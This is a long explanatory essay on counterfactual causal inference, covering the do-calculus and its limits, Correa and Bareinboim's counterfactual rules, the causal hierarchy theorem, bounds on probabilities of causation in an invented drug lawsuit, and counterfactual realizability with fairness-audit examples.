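Here we observe skill after the action. The people with a skill of 1 are the talented ones if nobody goes to college and the untalented ones if everybody does. These are different people, but both groups earn 10 because a skill of 1 always pays 10.

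If we ask with counterfactuals, college is worth a lot:

- E[Y_0 | Z = 1] = 5
- E[Y_1 | Z = 1] = 15

Here we observe skill before the hypothetical change, so the group stays the same. As in the earlier version of the example, half of them went to college. If the other half had gone too, they would earn more, and the average would rise from 10 to 15. If nobody had gone, the half who went would earn nothing, and the average would fall to 5.

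Pearl explains that people enter and leave the group with Z = z as we vary x in P(y | do(x), z), whereas we follow the same people throughout in P(Y_x = y | z). He thinks that when X affects Z, researchers rarely want P(y | do(x), z) for its own sake and mostly use it as an intermediate step towards the overall effect of X. He also notes that Rule 2 "cannot handle counterfactual expressions".

We could not recover the 5 and the 15 by running experiments either, because models that differ only in their equations can give the same experimental results but different counterfactual averages. Suppose instead that college raises the skill of untalented people from 0 to 2 and leaves talented people at 1. The diagram is the same. Without college, half of people still have a skill of 0 and half have 1. With college, half still have 1 and half have 2. This holds whether people chose or we assigned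 them. But now everyone whose skill is 1 is talented and would earn 10 with or without college, so both counterfactual averages are 10.

The two kinds of expression agree when X does not affect Z. If Z is a person's age, for example, it is the same before and after the action, so P(y | do(x), z) equals P(Y_x = y | z). They also agree whenever Z satisfies the back-door condition. Pearl's version of that condition allows Z to include some consequences of the treatment, provided they have no other connection with the outcome. If a drug stains the teeth and the stain is otherwise unrelated to recovery, it does not matter whether we look at the teeth before or after the action.

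### A calculus for counterfactuals

Shpitser and Pearl noted in their 2006 paper that some effects, including certain direct and indirect effects, cannot be written as interventional distributions. The next year they published algorithms for identifying counterfactual claims. Tikka (2022) implemented these in software, described in *Identifying Counterfactual Queries with the R Package cfid*. Given a diagram and a counterfactual expression, the program searches for a formula that uses experimental and observational data. It may instead report that no such formula exists, or that the expression has probability zero because it requires one variable to take two values at once.

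*Counterfactual Graphical Models* (Correa and Bareinboim, 2025) later gave three rules that, like Pearl's, a person can apply by hand. These rules rewrite potential responses, which can have different subscripts, instead of do-expressions. In the rules below, w stands for any further facts, actual or counterfactual.

- Consistency: P(Y_tx = y, X_t = x, w) = P(Y_t = y, X_t = x, w). If X would be x anyway when we set T to t, then also setting X to x changes nothing.
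- Independence: P(Y_r = y | X_t = x, w) = P(Y_r = y | w) if the facts in w d-separate Y_r from X_t in a special diagram, the ancestral multi-world network.
- Exclusion: P(Y_xz = y, w) = P(Y_z = y, w) if no chain of arrows leads from X to Y in the diagram without the arrows into Z. Once we have set Z, setting X as well then makes no difference to Y.

Of the three rules, consistency is the composition axiom stated for probabilities, and it holds for any diagram. Exclusion depends on which variables appear in which equations. Independence depends on which background factors different variables share, and it is the only rule that needs a new kind of diagram.

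A twin network represents what happened and what would have happened in one graph, but d-separation can miss independences in it. Tikka describes a case in which D affects Z, Z affects Y, and the treatment X affects neither D nor Z. We want to know whether Y_x is independent of D_x given the actual value of Z. Z_x always equals Z because X does not affect Z, so knowing Z blocks the path D_x → Z_x → Y_x. But if the network has separate nodes for Z and Z_x, d-separation treats the path as open, because we condition on Z and not on Z_x.

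Correa and Bareinboim avoid this by drawing each distinct variable only once. To build their network, we do the following:

1. We list the potential responses in the question and delete every subscript that makes no difference, so that Z_x becomes Z if X does not affect Z.
2. We add everything that affects these variables in their own hypothetical settings, delete idle subscripts again, and draw the arrows.
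3. If a variable still appears in several versions, we give them a shared background factor. We also turn each two-headed arrow into a background factor that points to every version of the variables it joins.

Ordinary d-separation then gives the right answer for any combination of settings. If it does not show two potential responses to be independent, they are dependent in at least one model with that diagram. The running time is about that of an ordinary d-separation test multiplied by the number of settings involved. Shpitser and Pearl's earlier construction could require exponentially many diagrams for a single question.

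### The effect of treatment on the treated

The do-calculus cannot express the question of how the people who took the drug would have fared without it, because P(y | do(x), x') would require X to be both x and x'. With subscripts, we can write the question as P(Y_x = y | x'), where x' is the treatment people received and x is the hypothetical one.

Correa and Bareinboim derive a formula for this in a diagram where age affects both treatment and survival. Every step also holds in the drug diagram, with the symptom Z in place of age. Here y_x means Y_x = y, and likewise for the other variables.

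1. P(y_x | x') = Σ_z P(y_x | z, x') P(z | x'), by ordinary probability.
2. = Σ_z P(y_x | z_x, x') P(z | x'), by exclusion. The drug does not affect the symptom, so Z and Z_x are the same.
3. = Σ_z P(y_xz | z_x, x') P(z | x'), by consistency. If the symptom would be z under x, setting it to z changes nothing.
4. = Σ_z P(y_xz | z, x') P(z | x'), by exclusion, which turns Z_x back into Z.
5. = Σ_z P(y_xz | z, x) P(z | x'), by independence. Among people with the same symptom, the treatment they had tells us nothing about how they would respond to x.
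6. = Σ_z P(y | z, x) P(z | x'), by consistency. Those who had treatment x and symptom z show us their response.

For step 5, the network of the drug example contains X, Z, Y_x and natural resistance, which points to both Z and Y_x. The only path from X to Y_x is X ← Z ← resistance → Y_x, and conditioning on Z blocks it.

The result resembles back-door adjustment, but it weights the symptom groups by their share among people who had x', rather than in the whole population. About 74 percent of those who took the drug have the symptom. So without the drug, their recovery rate would have been 0.74 × 0.70 + 0.26 × 0.31, or 0.60, the same figure we got earlier from the equations.

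This claim describes what would have happened to people who in fact received a different treatment, and we computed it from observational data and a causal diagram. Some counterfactual questions can therefore be answered without an experiment.

### An effect that joins two worlds

Exercise may reduce heart disease partly by lowering cholesterol and partly in other ways. The natural direct effect measures the part that does not go through cholesterol, by holding each person's cholesterol at the level that person would have had without the extra exercise. Setting everyone to the same level would answer a different question, since people's levels naturally differ.

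Similarly, courts consider whether an employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same.

Let X be exercise, W cholesterol and Y heart disease, with x for no exercise and x' for exercise. We write Y_{x',W_x} for a person's outcome if they exercised but their cholesterol were what it would have been without exercise. This is a nested counterfactual, because one potential response sits inside the subscript of another. To compute it for a given unit, we solve the equations with X = x, note the resulting value of W, and then solve them again with X = x' and W set to that value. The natural direct effect is

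P(Y_{x',W_x} = y) − P(Y_x = y)

In Correa and Bareinboim's diagram, exercise affects cholesterol, both affect heart disease, and hidden factors may influence both exercise and cholesterol. No hidden factor links heart disease with either of the others. The derivation begins by removing the nesting:

1. P(Y_{x',W_x} = y) = Σ_w P(y_x'w, w_x), by splitting people according to W_x and applying consistency. Among people with W_x = w, setting W to W_x is the same as setting it to w.
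2. = Σ_w P(y_x'w | w_x) P(w_x), by ordinary probability.
3. = Σ_w P(y_x'w | w_x') P(w_x), by independence. This is the step that joins two worlds.
4. = Σ_w P(y_x'w | w_x', x') P(w_x), by independence, which lets us add the fact that a person did exercise.
5. = Σ_w P(y | w, x') P(w_x), by consistency, applied first to W and then to Y.

In step 3 we replace the cholesterol level that people would have without exercise with the level they would have with it. This is valid only if a person's heart disease under exercise and cholesterol w is independent of the cholesterol that the same person would have had without exercise. This assumption is called cross-world independence because it relates two situations that no person can be in at once. Here it follows from the diagram, because cholesterol and heart disease share no background factors. If a hidden factor, such as a gene, affected both, the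 network would contain an open path and the step would fail. The diagram does not settle whether any experiment could check the assumption.

The same method gives P(Y_x = y) = Σ_w P(y | w, x) P(w_x), so the natural direct effect is

Σ_w [P(y | w, x') − P(y | w, x)] P(w_x)

We can estimate the terms in the brackets from records. In this diagram, estimating P(w_x) requires an experiment that assigns people to no exercise and measures their cholesterol, because hidden factors may influence both exercise and cholesterol.

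In an invented example, half of all people would have high cholesterol if they didn't exercise. Among people with high cholesterol, heart disease affects 30 percent of those who don't exercise and 20 percent of those who do. Among the rest, the figures are 10 and 6 percent. The formula then gives a natural direct effect of 0.5 × (−0.10) + 0.5 × (−0.04) = −0.07. So exercise would cut the rate of heart disease by seven percentage points even if it didn't change anyone's cholesterol.

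### How far the counterfactual calculus reaches

Correa and Bareinboim prove that their three rules are sound and complete for identification. Given a diagram and any combination of observational and experimental distributions, a counterfactual probability is identifiable exactly when some sequence of these rules and the ordinary rules of probability rewrites it in terms of those distributions.

They also show that the do-calculus is a special case. Rule 1 is the independence rule applied within a single setting. Rule 2 combines independence with consistency. Independence lets us condition on Z_x = z, and consistency then lets us drop z from the subscripts, because setting Z to the value it would have anyway changes nothing. Rule 3 is usually exclusion, but when Z affects something in W, we need independence, then consistency, then independence again.

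These rules, like Pearl's, start from a diagram that someone has to supply. Correa and Bareinboim accept that observational data alone cannot in general reveal the diagram, and that experiments may only narrow it down to a class of candidates. They call the diagram an assumption made out of necessity, and argue that it is often much easier to obtain than the model's equations.

The do-calculus cannot derive E[Y_1 | Z = 1] in the college example. The example's two models share a diagram and imply the same observational and experimental data, but they give different values for E[Y_1 | Z = 1]. Because the rules are sound, any formula derived from the diagram would have to be correct for both models, yet it would give the same value for both because their data are the same.

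## Why do experiments leave many counterfactuals open?

In a randomised trial of a drug for a dangerous illness, 10 percent of the patients who get the drug die, and so do 10 percent of those who get a placebo. Mueller and Pearl (2021) point out in *Personalized Decision Making* that this would happen if the drug had no effect on anybody, but also if it saved 10 percent of patients and killed another 10 percent.

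We can see why by sorting patients into response types. A response type is a patient's full pattern of responses to every treatment, and with one drug and two outcomes there are four. (Some critics doubt that every patient has a definite type.)

| Response type | With the drug | Without it | Share, drug 1 | Share, drug 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survives either way | survives | survives | 90% | 80% |
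| Saved by the drug | survives | dies | 0% | 10% |
| Killed by the drug | dies | survives | 0% | 10% |
| Dies either way | dies | dies | 10% | 0% |

The patients who die in the drug group are those the drug kills plus those who would die either way. The patients who die in the placebo group are those the drug would have saved plus those who would die either way. Both death rates are 10 percent for both drugs. They would also be 10 percent for a drug that saves 3 percent of patients, kills 3 percent and leaves 7 percent to die either way. The trial gives two death rates, but there are three unknown shares (the fourth follows because they add up to 100 percent). A larger trial would only measure the same two rates more precisely.

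We can write this as an SCM by making the response type a background factor and using an equation for survival that gives the outcome for each type and treatment. The two drugs then have the same diagram and the same equations, and differ only in P(U).

Patients would care about the difference. If the drug also eased pain for a while, anyone could safely take the first one for relief. People with mild pain would avoid the second, though desperate patients might hope to be among the 10 percent it saves.

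### The hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that for almost every SCM, experiments leave some counterfactual questions open. They compare the true SCM with every other SCM that has the same modelled variables. If all those with the same experimental results also gave the same answers to every counterfactual question, the counterfactual level would "collapse" into the level of actions, and experiments could settle every counterfactual question. Their Causal Hierarchy Theorem states that for almost every SCM, no level collapses into a lower one.

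"Almost every" here means that if we drew an SCM at random from any smooth distribution over SCMs, the probability that its levels collapse would be zero. One exception is a model where X is a coin flip and Y copies X. Experiments then show that Y is always 1 when we set X to 1 and always 0 when we set X to 0, so every unit must have the same response type. If the rates of Y = 1 under both settings moved even slightly away from 0 and 1, more than one mixture of response types would fit the results.

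For passive data, the proof shows that any SCM has a rival that fits the same records but predicts a different result for some action. The proof for experiments works by choosing two settings of the background factors that produce different responses and swapping those responses in a small fraction of cases.

They illustrate the swap with the example of the drug and the symptom. Among resistant patients who would not recover without the drug, most have doctors who prescribe it only for the symptom, so these patients recover if we induce the symptom and do not recover if we prevent it. A few have doctors who do the reverse, so they recover only if we prevent the symptom. Suppose we take 0.5 percent of the population out of each group, and replace those from the first with resistant patients who take the drug whether or not they have the symptom, and those from the second with resistant patients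 who take it in neither case. The hospital's records stay the same. So do the results of every experiment, because whatever we set, the swap removes and adds equal numbers of recoveries. But the share of patients who would recover both with and without the symptom rises by half a percentage point.

The theorem is about answering every counterfactual question from lower-level data alone. Bareinboim and colleagues warn that it is not a general impossibility result, because a diagram or other assumptions can make particular questions answerable. For example, records and a diagram were enough to find the effect of treatment on the treated. Sometimes we don't need a diagram. If nobody in the trial's drug group had died, we would know that the drug kills nobody and that it would have prevented every death in the placebo group.

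### Probabilities of causation

Even when a trial cannot determine the answer to a counterfactual question, it can narrow the range of possible answers. *Probabilities of causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2000) derived bounds on three quantities. Here x means that the cause was present and x' that it was absent, while y means that the outcome occurred and y' that it did not.

- The probability of necessity, introduced earlier, is P(Y_x' = y' | x, y), the chance that the outcome needed the cause.
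- The probability of sufficiency, P(Y_x = y | x', y'), is the probability that the cause would have produced the outcome, given that neither occurred.
- The probability of necessity and sufficiency, P(Y_x = y, Y_x' = y'), is the probability that the outcome would occur with the cause and would not occur without it.

If the outcome is survival, all three measure how common the "saved by the drug" type is, but in different groups. The probability of necessity is the share of this type among people who took the drug and survived. The probability of sufficiency is its share among people who went without and died, and the last quantity is its share in the whole population. Since everyone of this type either took the drug and survived or went without and died, the three are related:

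P(Y_x = y, Y_x' = y') = P(x, y) × necessity + P(x', y') × sufficiency

For the drug and the symptom, we already know both probabilities. The formula gives 0.215 × 0.30 + 0.483 × 0.022 = 0.075, so the drug makes the difference to recovery for 7.5 percent of the population.

Tian and Pearl also use these quantities to explain why people blame a fire on the match and not the oxygen. The fire needed both, so each has a probability of necessity of 1. But striking a match is nearly always sufficient because oxygen is nearly always present, while oxygen is rarely sufficient because people rarely strike matches.

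With only a trial to go on, the limits on the share saved are

max(0, P(Y_x = y) − P(Y_x' = y)) ≤ P(Y_x = y, Y_x' = y') ≤ min(P(Y_x = y), P(Y_x' = y'))

The share of people the drug saves must be at least as large as the rise in the survival rate. It can't be larger than the share who survive with the drug or the share who die without it. In the trial where 10 percent of each group died, the survival rate does not rise and only 10 percent die without the drug, so the share saved lies between 0 and 10 percent. Tian and Pearl proved that these bounds are sharp, meaning nobody can narrow them without more data or stronger assumptions.

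More detailed results from the same trial can help. Suppose half the patients were men, 20 percent of the men died on the drug and none died on the placebo, and the women's results were the reverse. The overall death rates would still be 10 percent in each group, but we would know that the drug kills a fifth of men and saves a fifth of women.

### Letting people choose

Researchers can also observe what happens to people who decide for themselves whether to take the drug. Such data can mislead, as the hospital's records did, but Mueller and Pearl show that they can be useful.

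Suppose that after the trial, researchers survey similar patients who could choose whether to take the drug, and find that all of them survived. Then no patients would die either way, since otherwise some of the surveyed patients would have died. So everyone who died in the trial was either killed by the drug or would have been saved by it. This must be the second drug, and the surveyed patients must each have made the choice that kept them alive.

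Suppose the survey instead finds that everyone who chose the drug died and everyone who refused it survived. The drug saved none of those who took it, and it would not have saved any of those who refused it, because they survived without it. So the drug saves nobody, and since the trial found no effect on average, it kills nobody either.

Real data are rarely this extreme, so Tian and Pearl worked out bounds for any combination of trial and survey. They split each response type into those who would choose the drug and those who would not, which makes eight groups of unknown size. They then calculate the largest and smallest share saved that fits both the trial and the survey. The lower bound is the largest of

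- 0
- P(Y_x = y) − P(Y_x' = y)
- P(y) − P(Y_x' = y)
- P(Y_x = y) − P(y)

and the upper bound is the smallest of

- P(Y_x = y)
- P(Y_x' = y')
- P(x, y) + P(x', y')
- P(Y_x = y) − P(Y_x' = y) + P(x, y') + P(x', y)

P(y) is the overall survival rate when people choose for themselves whether to take the drug. If more people survive when they can choose than when nobody takes the drug, the drug must have saved the extra ones, which is why the lower bound includes its third term.

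We can test this on the drug-and-symptom example, where we know that 7.5 percent of people recover only with the drug. An experiment alone would put this share between 0 and 25 percent. Adding the hospital's records narrows the range to between 4.2 and 15.2 percent.

### A lawsuit over a drug

Tian and Pearl apply their bounds to an imaginary lawsuit. Mr A took a drug to relieve a symptom of his disease and died, and his side is suing the manufacturer. The court has a trial and a survey, with these numbers of deaths:

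| | Drug | No drug |
|---|---|---|
| Trial, deaths per 1,000 | 16 | 14 |
| People who chose for themselves, deaths per 1,000 | 2 | 28 |

The manufacturer argues that the trial shows only a slight rise in deaths. It also argues that speculation about who would have lived is metaphysics, and that the court should ignore the survey because the sickest patients may be more likely to choose the drug. The plaintiff replies that the trial describes patients in general, while Mr A chose the drug himself and died.

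From the trial alone, one might take the excess deaths on the drug, 16 − 14, as a share of the 16 and put the probability that it killed Mr A at 12.5 percent. To use both sources, let y now mean death. The lower bound on the probability of necessity is

(P(y) − P(Y_x' = y)) / P(x, y) = (0.015 − 0.014) / 0.001 = 1

So it is certain that Mr A would have survived without the drug.

To see why, imagine 2,000 people who choose for themselves whether to take the drug, as in the survey, and suppose half take it. Two of the takers die, and so do 28 of the others. We know from the trial that if none of the 2,000 had taken the drug, 1.4 percent of them, or 28, would have died. The 28 deaths among people who didn't take it already account for all of those, so none of the takers would have died without the drug, and the drug killed the two who did die. The terminally ill patients were therefore avoiding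 the drug, the opposite of what the manufacturer claimed.

Neither the trial nor the survey can show this alone. The trial doesn't record which patients would choose the drug, and the survey doesn't record what would have happened to the takers without it. We can combine them only if both samples come from the same population and people respond to the drug in the same way whether they chose it or a researcher assigned it. Tian and Pearl regard this as the assumption that lets us apply any experiment to the outside world.

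They admit that they contrived the numbers, and the result is very sensitive to small changes in them. If 15 people in the trial's no-drug group had died instead of 14, the lower bound would have been 0. If 13 had died, the trial and the survey would have been inconsistent, because 28 of the 2,000 people in the survey died without taking the drug, while the trial would imply only 26 deaths if none of the 2,000 had taken it. Real trials can't measure death rates that precisely, so a court would have to allow for sampling error before relying on such a bound.

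### More probable than not

In a civil case, the plaintiff usually has to show that it is more probable than not that the injury would not have happened without the defendant's act. Tian and Pearl note that this standard combines a probability with a counterfactual. If we interpret it as a probability of necessity above 0.5, statistics can sometimes show that the plaintiff has met it.

*The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) gives the example of Ann, who took aspirin for a headache and recovered. In a large trial, 30 percent of people recovered with aspirin and 12 percent without it. So between 18 and 30 percent of people would recover only with aspirin. Dividing by the 30 percent who recover with it gives a probability between 0.6 and 1 that aspirin cured Ann.

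In general, the lower bound on the probability of necessity is 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the relative risk, the rate of the outcome with the exposure divided by the rate without it. For aspirin, the relative risk is 30/12, or 2.5. A relative risk above 2 makes the probability of necessity greater than 0.5, which is why lawyers and epidemiologists often use 2 as a threshold. The bound assumes no confounding, meaning that exposed people would have had the outcome at the same rate as unexposed people if they had not been exposed.

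Dawid and colleagues accept this calculation but object to several ways people use it. One objection is that a relative risk below 2 does not show that the exposure probably wasn't the cause. If 18 percent had recovered with aspirin and 12 percent without, the relative risk would be only 1.5, but the probability that aspirin caused a given recovery among those who took it would be somewhere between 1/3 and 1. Courts have differed over this. According to *Causality and Association* (2007), some American cases suggest that a relative risk above 2 is enough to meet the standard, but there is equal authority that the law does not strictly require it. In the Australian case *Seltsam*, the plaintiff argued that asbestos had caused kidney cancer even though the relative risk was less than 2. The predominant view in that case was that a court must actually be persuaded, which is not a matter of applying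 probabilities mechanically.

Another objection is that the probability depends on who is judging. Ann already knows how bad her headache is. An onlooker doesn't, but might infer from her taking aspirin that it was bad, and so expect her to do worse than people in the trial, with or without aspirin. The onlooker then can't treat her as a typical participant. Dawid and colleagues consider the assumptions that connect the trial to Ann highly restrictive and often inappropriate.

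The question "but for the exposure" can also be ambiguous. If Ann had not taken two aspirins, she might have taken none, or three, or some paracetamol. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021) gives the example of Juanita, who took 80 mg of the statin Lipitor every day for three years and developed diabetes. A court could compare this with taking 40 mg, taking it for two years, or not taking it at all, and get different answers. Questions about what caused a death also need a time limit, since everyone dies eventually.

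Sometimes it isn't clear what to hold fixed. American states sued tobacco companies for the extra health costs caused by concealing the dangers of smoking. If the companies had told the truth, people would have given up smoking and lived longer, which might have cost the health services more. To award damages, a court seems to need to compare what happened with a world in which people lived just as long but were healthier, even though the companies' conduct affected how long they lived. Data can't settle whether the court should make this comparison.

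Dawid's camp and Pearl's agree that data usually narrow the answer to a counterfactual question only to an interval of possible values. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) concludes that this would be true even with the best possible data on the effects of an exposure. Dawid and colleagues also use potential outcomes to study the causes of a known effect, because they think there is currently no other way. They consider potential outcomes unnecessary for predicting the effects of actions.

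### What assumptions can buy

An analyst who wants one number instead of an interval has to assume something about how people respond. The most common assumption is monotonicity, which for a drug means it harms nobody. The "killed by the drug" type then disappears, and the share saved equals the rise in the survival rate. Under monotonicity, the drug in the trial with 10 percent deaths in both groups would have to be the useless one. If aspirin never prevents a recovery, the probability that it cured Ann is exactly 0.6. Epidemiologists often calculate 1 − 1/RR and call it the "attributable fraction". Tian and Pearl point out that this equals the probability of necessity only under monotonicity and no confounding, and that researchers rarely state these assumptions.

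Assuming monotonicity means assuming the answer to a question we may care about, namely whether the drug kills anyone. We can't confirm monotonicity by looking at individuals, because we never see both responses in the same person, but data can refute it. If a drug harms nobody, or helps nobody, the survival rate when people choose for themselves must lie between the rates when nobody takes it and when everybody does. In the drug-and-symptom example, 44 percent recover when their doctors choose, compared with 40 percent if nobody takes the drug and 25 percent if everybody does. Since 44 is not between 25 and 40, the drug must help some people and harm others.

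Sometimes the design of a trial guarantees a version of monotonicity. If people in the control group have no way to get the treatment, no one would take it only when assigned to the control group.

For outcomes such as exam scores, researchers often assume additive noise, meaning that a person's background factor adds the same amount to their outcome whatever the treatment. Joe's first exam model had additive noise, so we could find his U_Y by subtraction and reuse it. Han, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *CAFE* that the records and the correct diagram determine each person's counterfactual outcome if noise is additive for every variable, we observe all the variables, and the noise terms are independent.

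But we have to know the diagram, and different diagrams can fit the same records. If X and Y are correlated and both follow a bell curve, the records may fit "X affects Y" and "Y affects X" equally well. Changing Joe's X would change his Y only if the first diagram is right. Han and colleagues therefore trained a neural network on simulated examples to average over the plausible diagrams and report a range of outcomes when the diagrams imply different ones. Of the methods they compared, it had the lowest average error on six of seven test datasets.

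Additive noise also implies that two people with the same measured characteristics gain the same amount from a treatment, which rules out the kind of variation that made the two drugs in the trial different. In Joe's second model, U_Y changed how much he gained from homework, so additive noise would have been the wrong assumption.

A weaker assumption is that people keep their rank. If Joe scores higher than 80 percent of students with the same homework and sessions, then with more homework he would still score higher than 80 percent of the students who did that much. People can gain different amounts under this assumption, and we can work out those amounts from the data. If scores spread out as homework increases, someone near the top gains more than someone near the bottom.

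Chen and Du (2025), in *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability*, studied when assumptions of this kind are enough to answer every counterfactual question. They show that we don't need to recover the true background factors, because relabelling them doesn't change any answer. They prove results for two classes of model. In one, each value of a variable corresponds to exactly one value of its background factor once its causes are fixed. In the other, each variable also increases with its background factor.

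These conditions suit measured quantities better than survival, where many different background factors lead to the same outcome. They are also harder to state when the outcome has many parts, such as an image, because images have no obvious ranking. Suppose we measure two things about each patient, such as blood pressure and cholesterol, and the plotted points form a round cloud. If the cloud looks the same with and without a treatment, the treatment may do nothing, or it may rotate the cloud by a quarter turn, so that people with high blood pressure get high cholesterol instead.

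De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025), in *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*, rule out such rotations by requiring the mechanism to turn background factors into outcomes with as little total movement as possible. They prove that only one mechanism meets this requirement if there is no hidden confounding and the distributions are smooth enough. We can't check from the data whether the real mechanism meets it, since a rotated mechanism would fit them just as well.

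*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) keeps the interval and adds assumptions only to narrow it. The paper studies an agent that moves step by step between states with known probabilities. In one small example, the agent started in state 0, where it could stay or move to state 1 or state 2, and it moved to state 1. From state 1, it moves to state 0 with probability 0.4 and to state 2 with probability 0.6. But given the observed move, the probability that it would have gone to each of these states if it had started in state 1 could be anything from 0 to 1 with no further assumptions. A popular model called Gumbel-max gives exact probabilities of 0.35 for state 0 and 0.65 for state 2, but other models that fit the same data give different ones.

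One assumption that Lally and colleagues add is that an outcome that was possible but did not happen cannot be more likely in the counterfactual than it would normally be. The agent could have reached state 0 or state 2 but reached neither, so the counterfactual probabilities of these states can be at most 0.4 and 0.6. Since they must add up to 1, they are exactly 0.4 and 0.6. Lally and colleagues defend the assumption as reasonable, but no experiment on the agent could confirm it.

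## Which counterfactual claims can an experiment test?

Lally and colleagues' agent cannot make the same move from two different states, and a patient cannot both take a drug and go without it. In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland gave the name "fundamental problem of causal inference" to the fact that we see how a unit responds to one treatment but never how it would have responded to the other. A trial avoids this problem by comparing averages. Many researchers concluded that no experiment could sample from a counterfactual distribution. Dawid held this view in 2000, and so did Shpitser and Pearl in 2007, although they valued counterfactuals more than he did.

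Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025) showed in *Counterfactual Realizability* that this conclusion goes too far. Some counterfactual claims combine facts that researchers can collect from the same person, and researchers can estimate these claims by direct measurement.

### Recording a choice and then overriding it

In an ordinary trial, a coin toss decides who gets the drug, so we don't learn whom the doctors would have treated. But a researcher can ask for and record each doctor's choice before tossing the coin. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl described this kind of design in 2015.

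In the drug-and-symptom example, this experiment would show that among patients whose doctors wanted to prescribe the drug, 74 percent recover if the coin assigns them the drug and 60 percent recover if it does not. Among patients whose doctors wanted to withhold it, 5 percent recover with the drug and 32 percent without it. The 60 percent is the figure we needed for the effect of treatment on the treated. Earlier we got it from a formula that relied on the diagram and on a record of each patient's symptom, but in this experiment the researcher can get it just by counting recoveries.

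When a treatment has only two options, an ordinary trial combined with the hospital's records gives the same figure as the experiment, by subtraction. If nobody took the drug, 40 percent of all patients would recover. Untreated patients who recovered make up 22.7 percent of the population, so the other 17.3 percent must be among the 29 percent who took the drug. So 60 percent of those who took the drug (17.3 / 29) would have recovered without it. With three or more treatments, the remainder includes people who chose different treatments, and subtraction cannot separate them.

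The design assumes that the choice a doctor states is the one the doctor would really have made. Researchers can partly check this, because patients who happen to be assigned what their doctor wanted should recover at the same rates, 74 and 32 percent, as patients outside the study. The check would not show whether patients do worse because they know a coin has overruled their doctor.

Raghavan and Bareinboim generalise the idea and call it counterfactual randomization. The researcher sets the value of X that a later mechanism receives, while X itself keeps its natural value and is still recorded. The intervention do(x) changes the value received by every mechanism that depends on X. Counterfactual randomization can change it for one mechanism and leave the others alone, or give two mechanisms different values of X in the same unit.

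### One pass through each mechanism

Raghavan and Bareinboim's one physical assumption about all experiments is that a unit can go through each causal mechanism at most once. After a patient's body has responded to the drug, it cannot respond to a placebo in the same circumstances. An antidote does not restore those circumstances, since the patient may have developed a tolerance. They would treat the patient's second attempt as a new unit with unknown background factors.

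A distribution is realizable if the experimenter can perform some sequence of actions that draws samples from it, whichever SCM with the given diagram is true. An identifiable quantity is one we can calculate from data we already have.

Their algorithm decides whether a distribution is realizable, and produces a sample if it is:

1. Pick a unit at random and take the variables in causal order, causes before effects.
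2. For each potential response in the claim, work out what every mechanism leading to it must receive. If the response has x in its subscript, the mechanisms that use X on the way to it must receive x. They must receive the natural values of everything else.
3. Stop if two responses require the same mechanism to receive different values, if the experimenter has no means of supplying a value, or if supplying it would erase something that has to go on record.
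4. Otherwise randomise, discard the unit if the random values are not the ones the claim needs, and record the responses.

Raghavan and Bareinboim prove that the algorithm fails only when no experiment with the available actions would work. They also give a shortcut for an experimenter who can set the input to every mechanism separately. The experimenter lists the potential responses in the claim, along with every variable that affects each response under that response's own setting. The distribution is realizable exactly when no variable appears in the list under two different settings.

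In a diagram where X affects Y and nothing else matters, we can apply the shortcut to three claims:

- P(Y_x, X), the distribution behind the effect of treatment on the treated, passes. The list is Y_x and X, two different variables.
- P(Y_x, X, Y), the distribution behind the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency, fails, because Y appears both as Y_x and with its natural value. The patient's body would have to respond twice.
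- P(Y_x, Y_x'), the distribution of response types, fails for the same reason.

The last result is Holland's fundamental problem, which researchers have often taken as a starting point but which here follows from the rule that each mechanism runs once. The rule also settles cases that Holland's problem leaves open, such as P(Y_x, Z_x'), the joint distribution of two different variables' responses to incompatible values of X.

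The diagram determines whether that distribution is realizable. Suppose two offices each read an applicant's CV, and we want to know how one would respond to one name and the other to a different name. We can send them copies with different names. But if a clerk reads the CV and writes a summary for both offices, the clerk would have to read it under both names, so the experiment is impossible.

### The colour of a car

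Raghavan and Bareinboim imagine a city that wants software to issue speeding tickets from traffic footage. Auditors worry that the software penalises cars of certain colours. Colour might affect tickets indirectly, because other drivers and pedestrians react to a red car in ways that change its speed. The auditors care about the direct effect of colour on the software's decision, with the car's speed staying as it was.

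A trial that gives drivers cars of random colours would not settle this. A hidden factor might affect both speeding and tickets. For example, roadworks might slow a car and also confuse the software. The formula we used for exercise and heart disease requires that no such factor exist.

The auditors instead take footage of blue cars and edit it so that the cars look red. In the derivation, X is the colour of the car, W the colour of the pixels, Z whether the car was speeding and Y whether the software issues a ticket:

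1. P(Y_{W=red} | X = blue) is the rate of tickets for blue cars that editors have turned red. The auditors measure this.
2. = P(Y_{W=red,Z} | X = blue), because editing leaves the speed as it was.
3. = P(Y_{W=red,Z_blue} | X = blue), by consistency. The speed of a blue car is its speed when blue.
4. = P(Y_{X=red,Z_blue} | X = blue), because the software learns the colour only from the pixels.
5. = P(Y_{X=red,Z_blue}), because colour shares no background factors with speed or tickets.

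The driver drives a blue car, the software receives an image of a red one, and each mechanism runs once. Subtracting the ticket rate when all cars are blue from the ticket rate in this setup gives the natural direct effect.

### Two decisions about one applicant

In another of their examples, a college trains one model to screen applications for admission and another to screen them for financial aid, both on past decisions by two possibly biased committees. Y = 1 means an applicant clears the admission screen, and Z = 0 means the applicant is refused aid. The college wants to be sure that an applicant of race x_1 who clears admission and is refused aid would also have been refused aid if their race had been the other one, x_0. Its target is therefore the gap between P(Y_{x_1} = 1, Z_{x_1} = 0) and P(Y_{x_1} = 1, Z_{x_0} = 0).

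The second of these probabilities involves outcomes under two different settings of race, and the college can't calculate it from the diagram and ordinary experiments. So it trains the models with penalties based on interventional quantities instead. One penalty multiplies the separate rates of admission and refusal, as if the two decisions were independent. The other changes race for both models at once and compares how often applicants are admitted without aid.

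An invented example shows how both penalties can miss the problem. Suppose half of applicants have a CV of kind A and half of kind B. Under race x_1, A applicants clear admission but don't get aid, while B applicants get aid but don't clear admission. Under race x_0, these outcomes are swapped. For either race, half of applicants clear admission, half are refused aid, and half are admitted without aid, so both penalties are zero. Yet every applicant who clears admission under x_1 is refused aid and would have received it if the aid model had been given x_0 instead, so the gap the college cares about is 50 percentage points.

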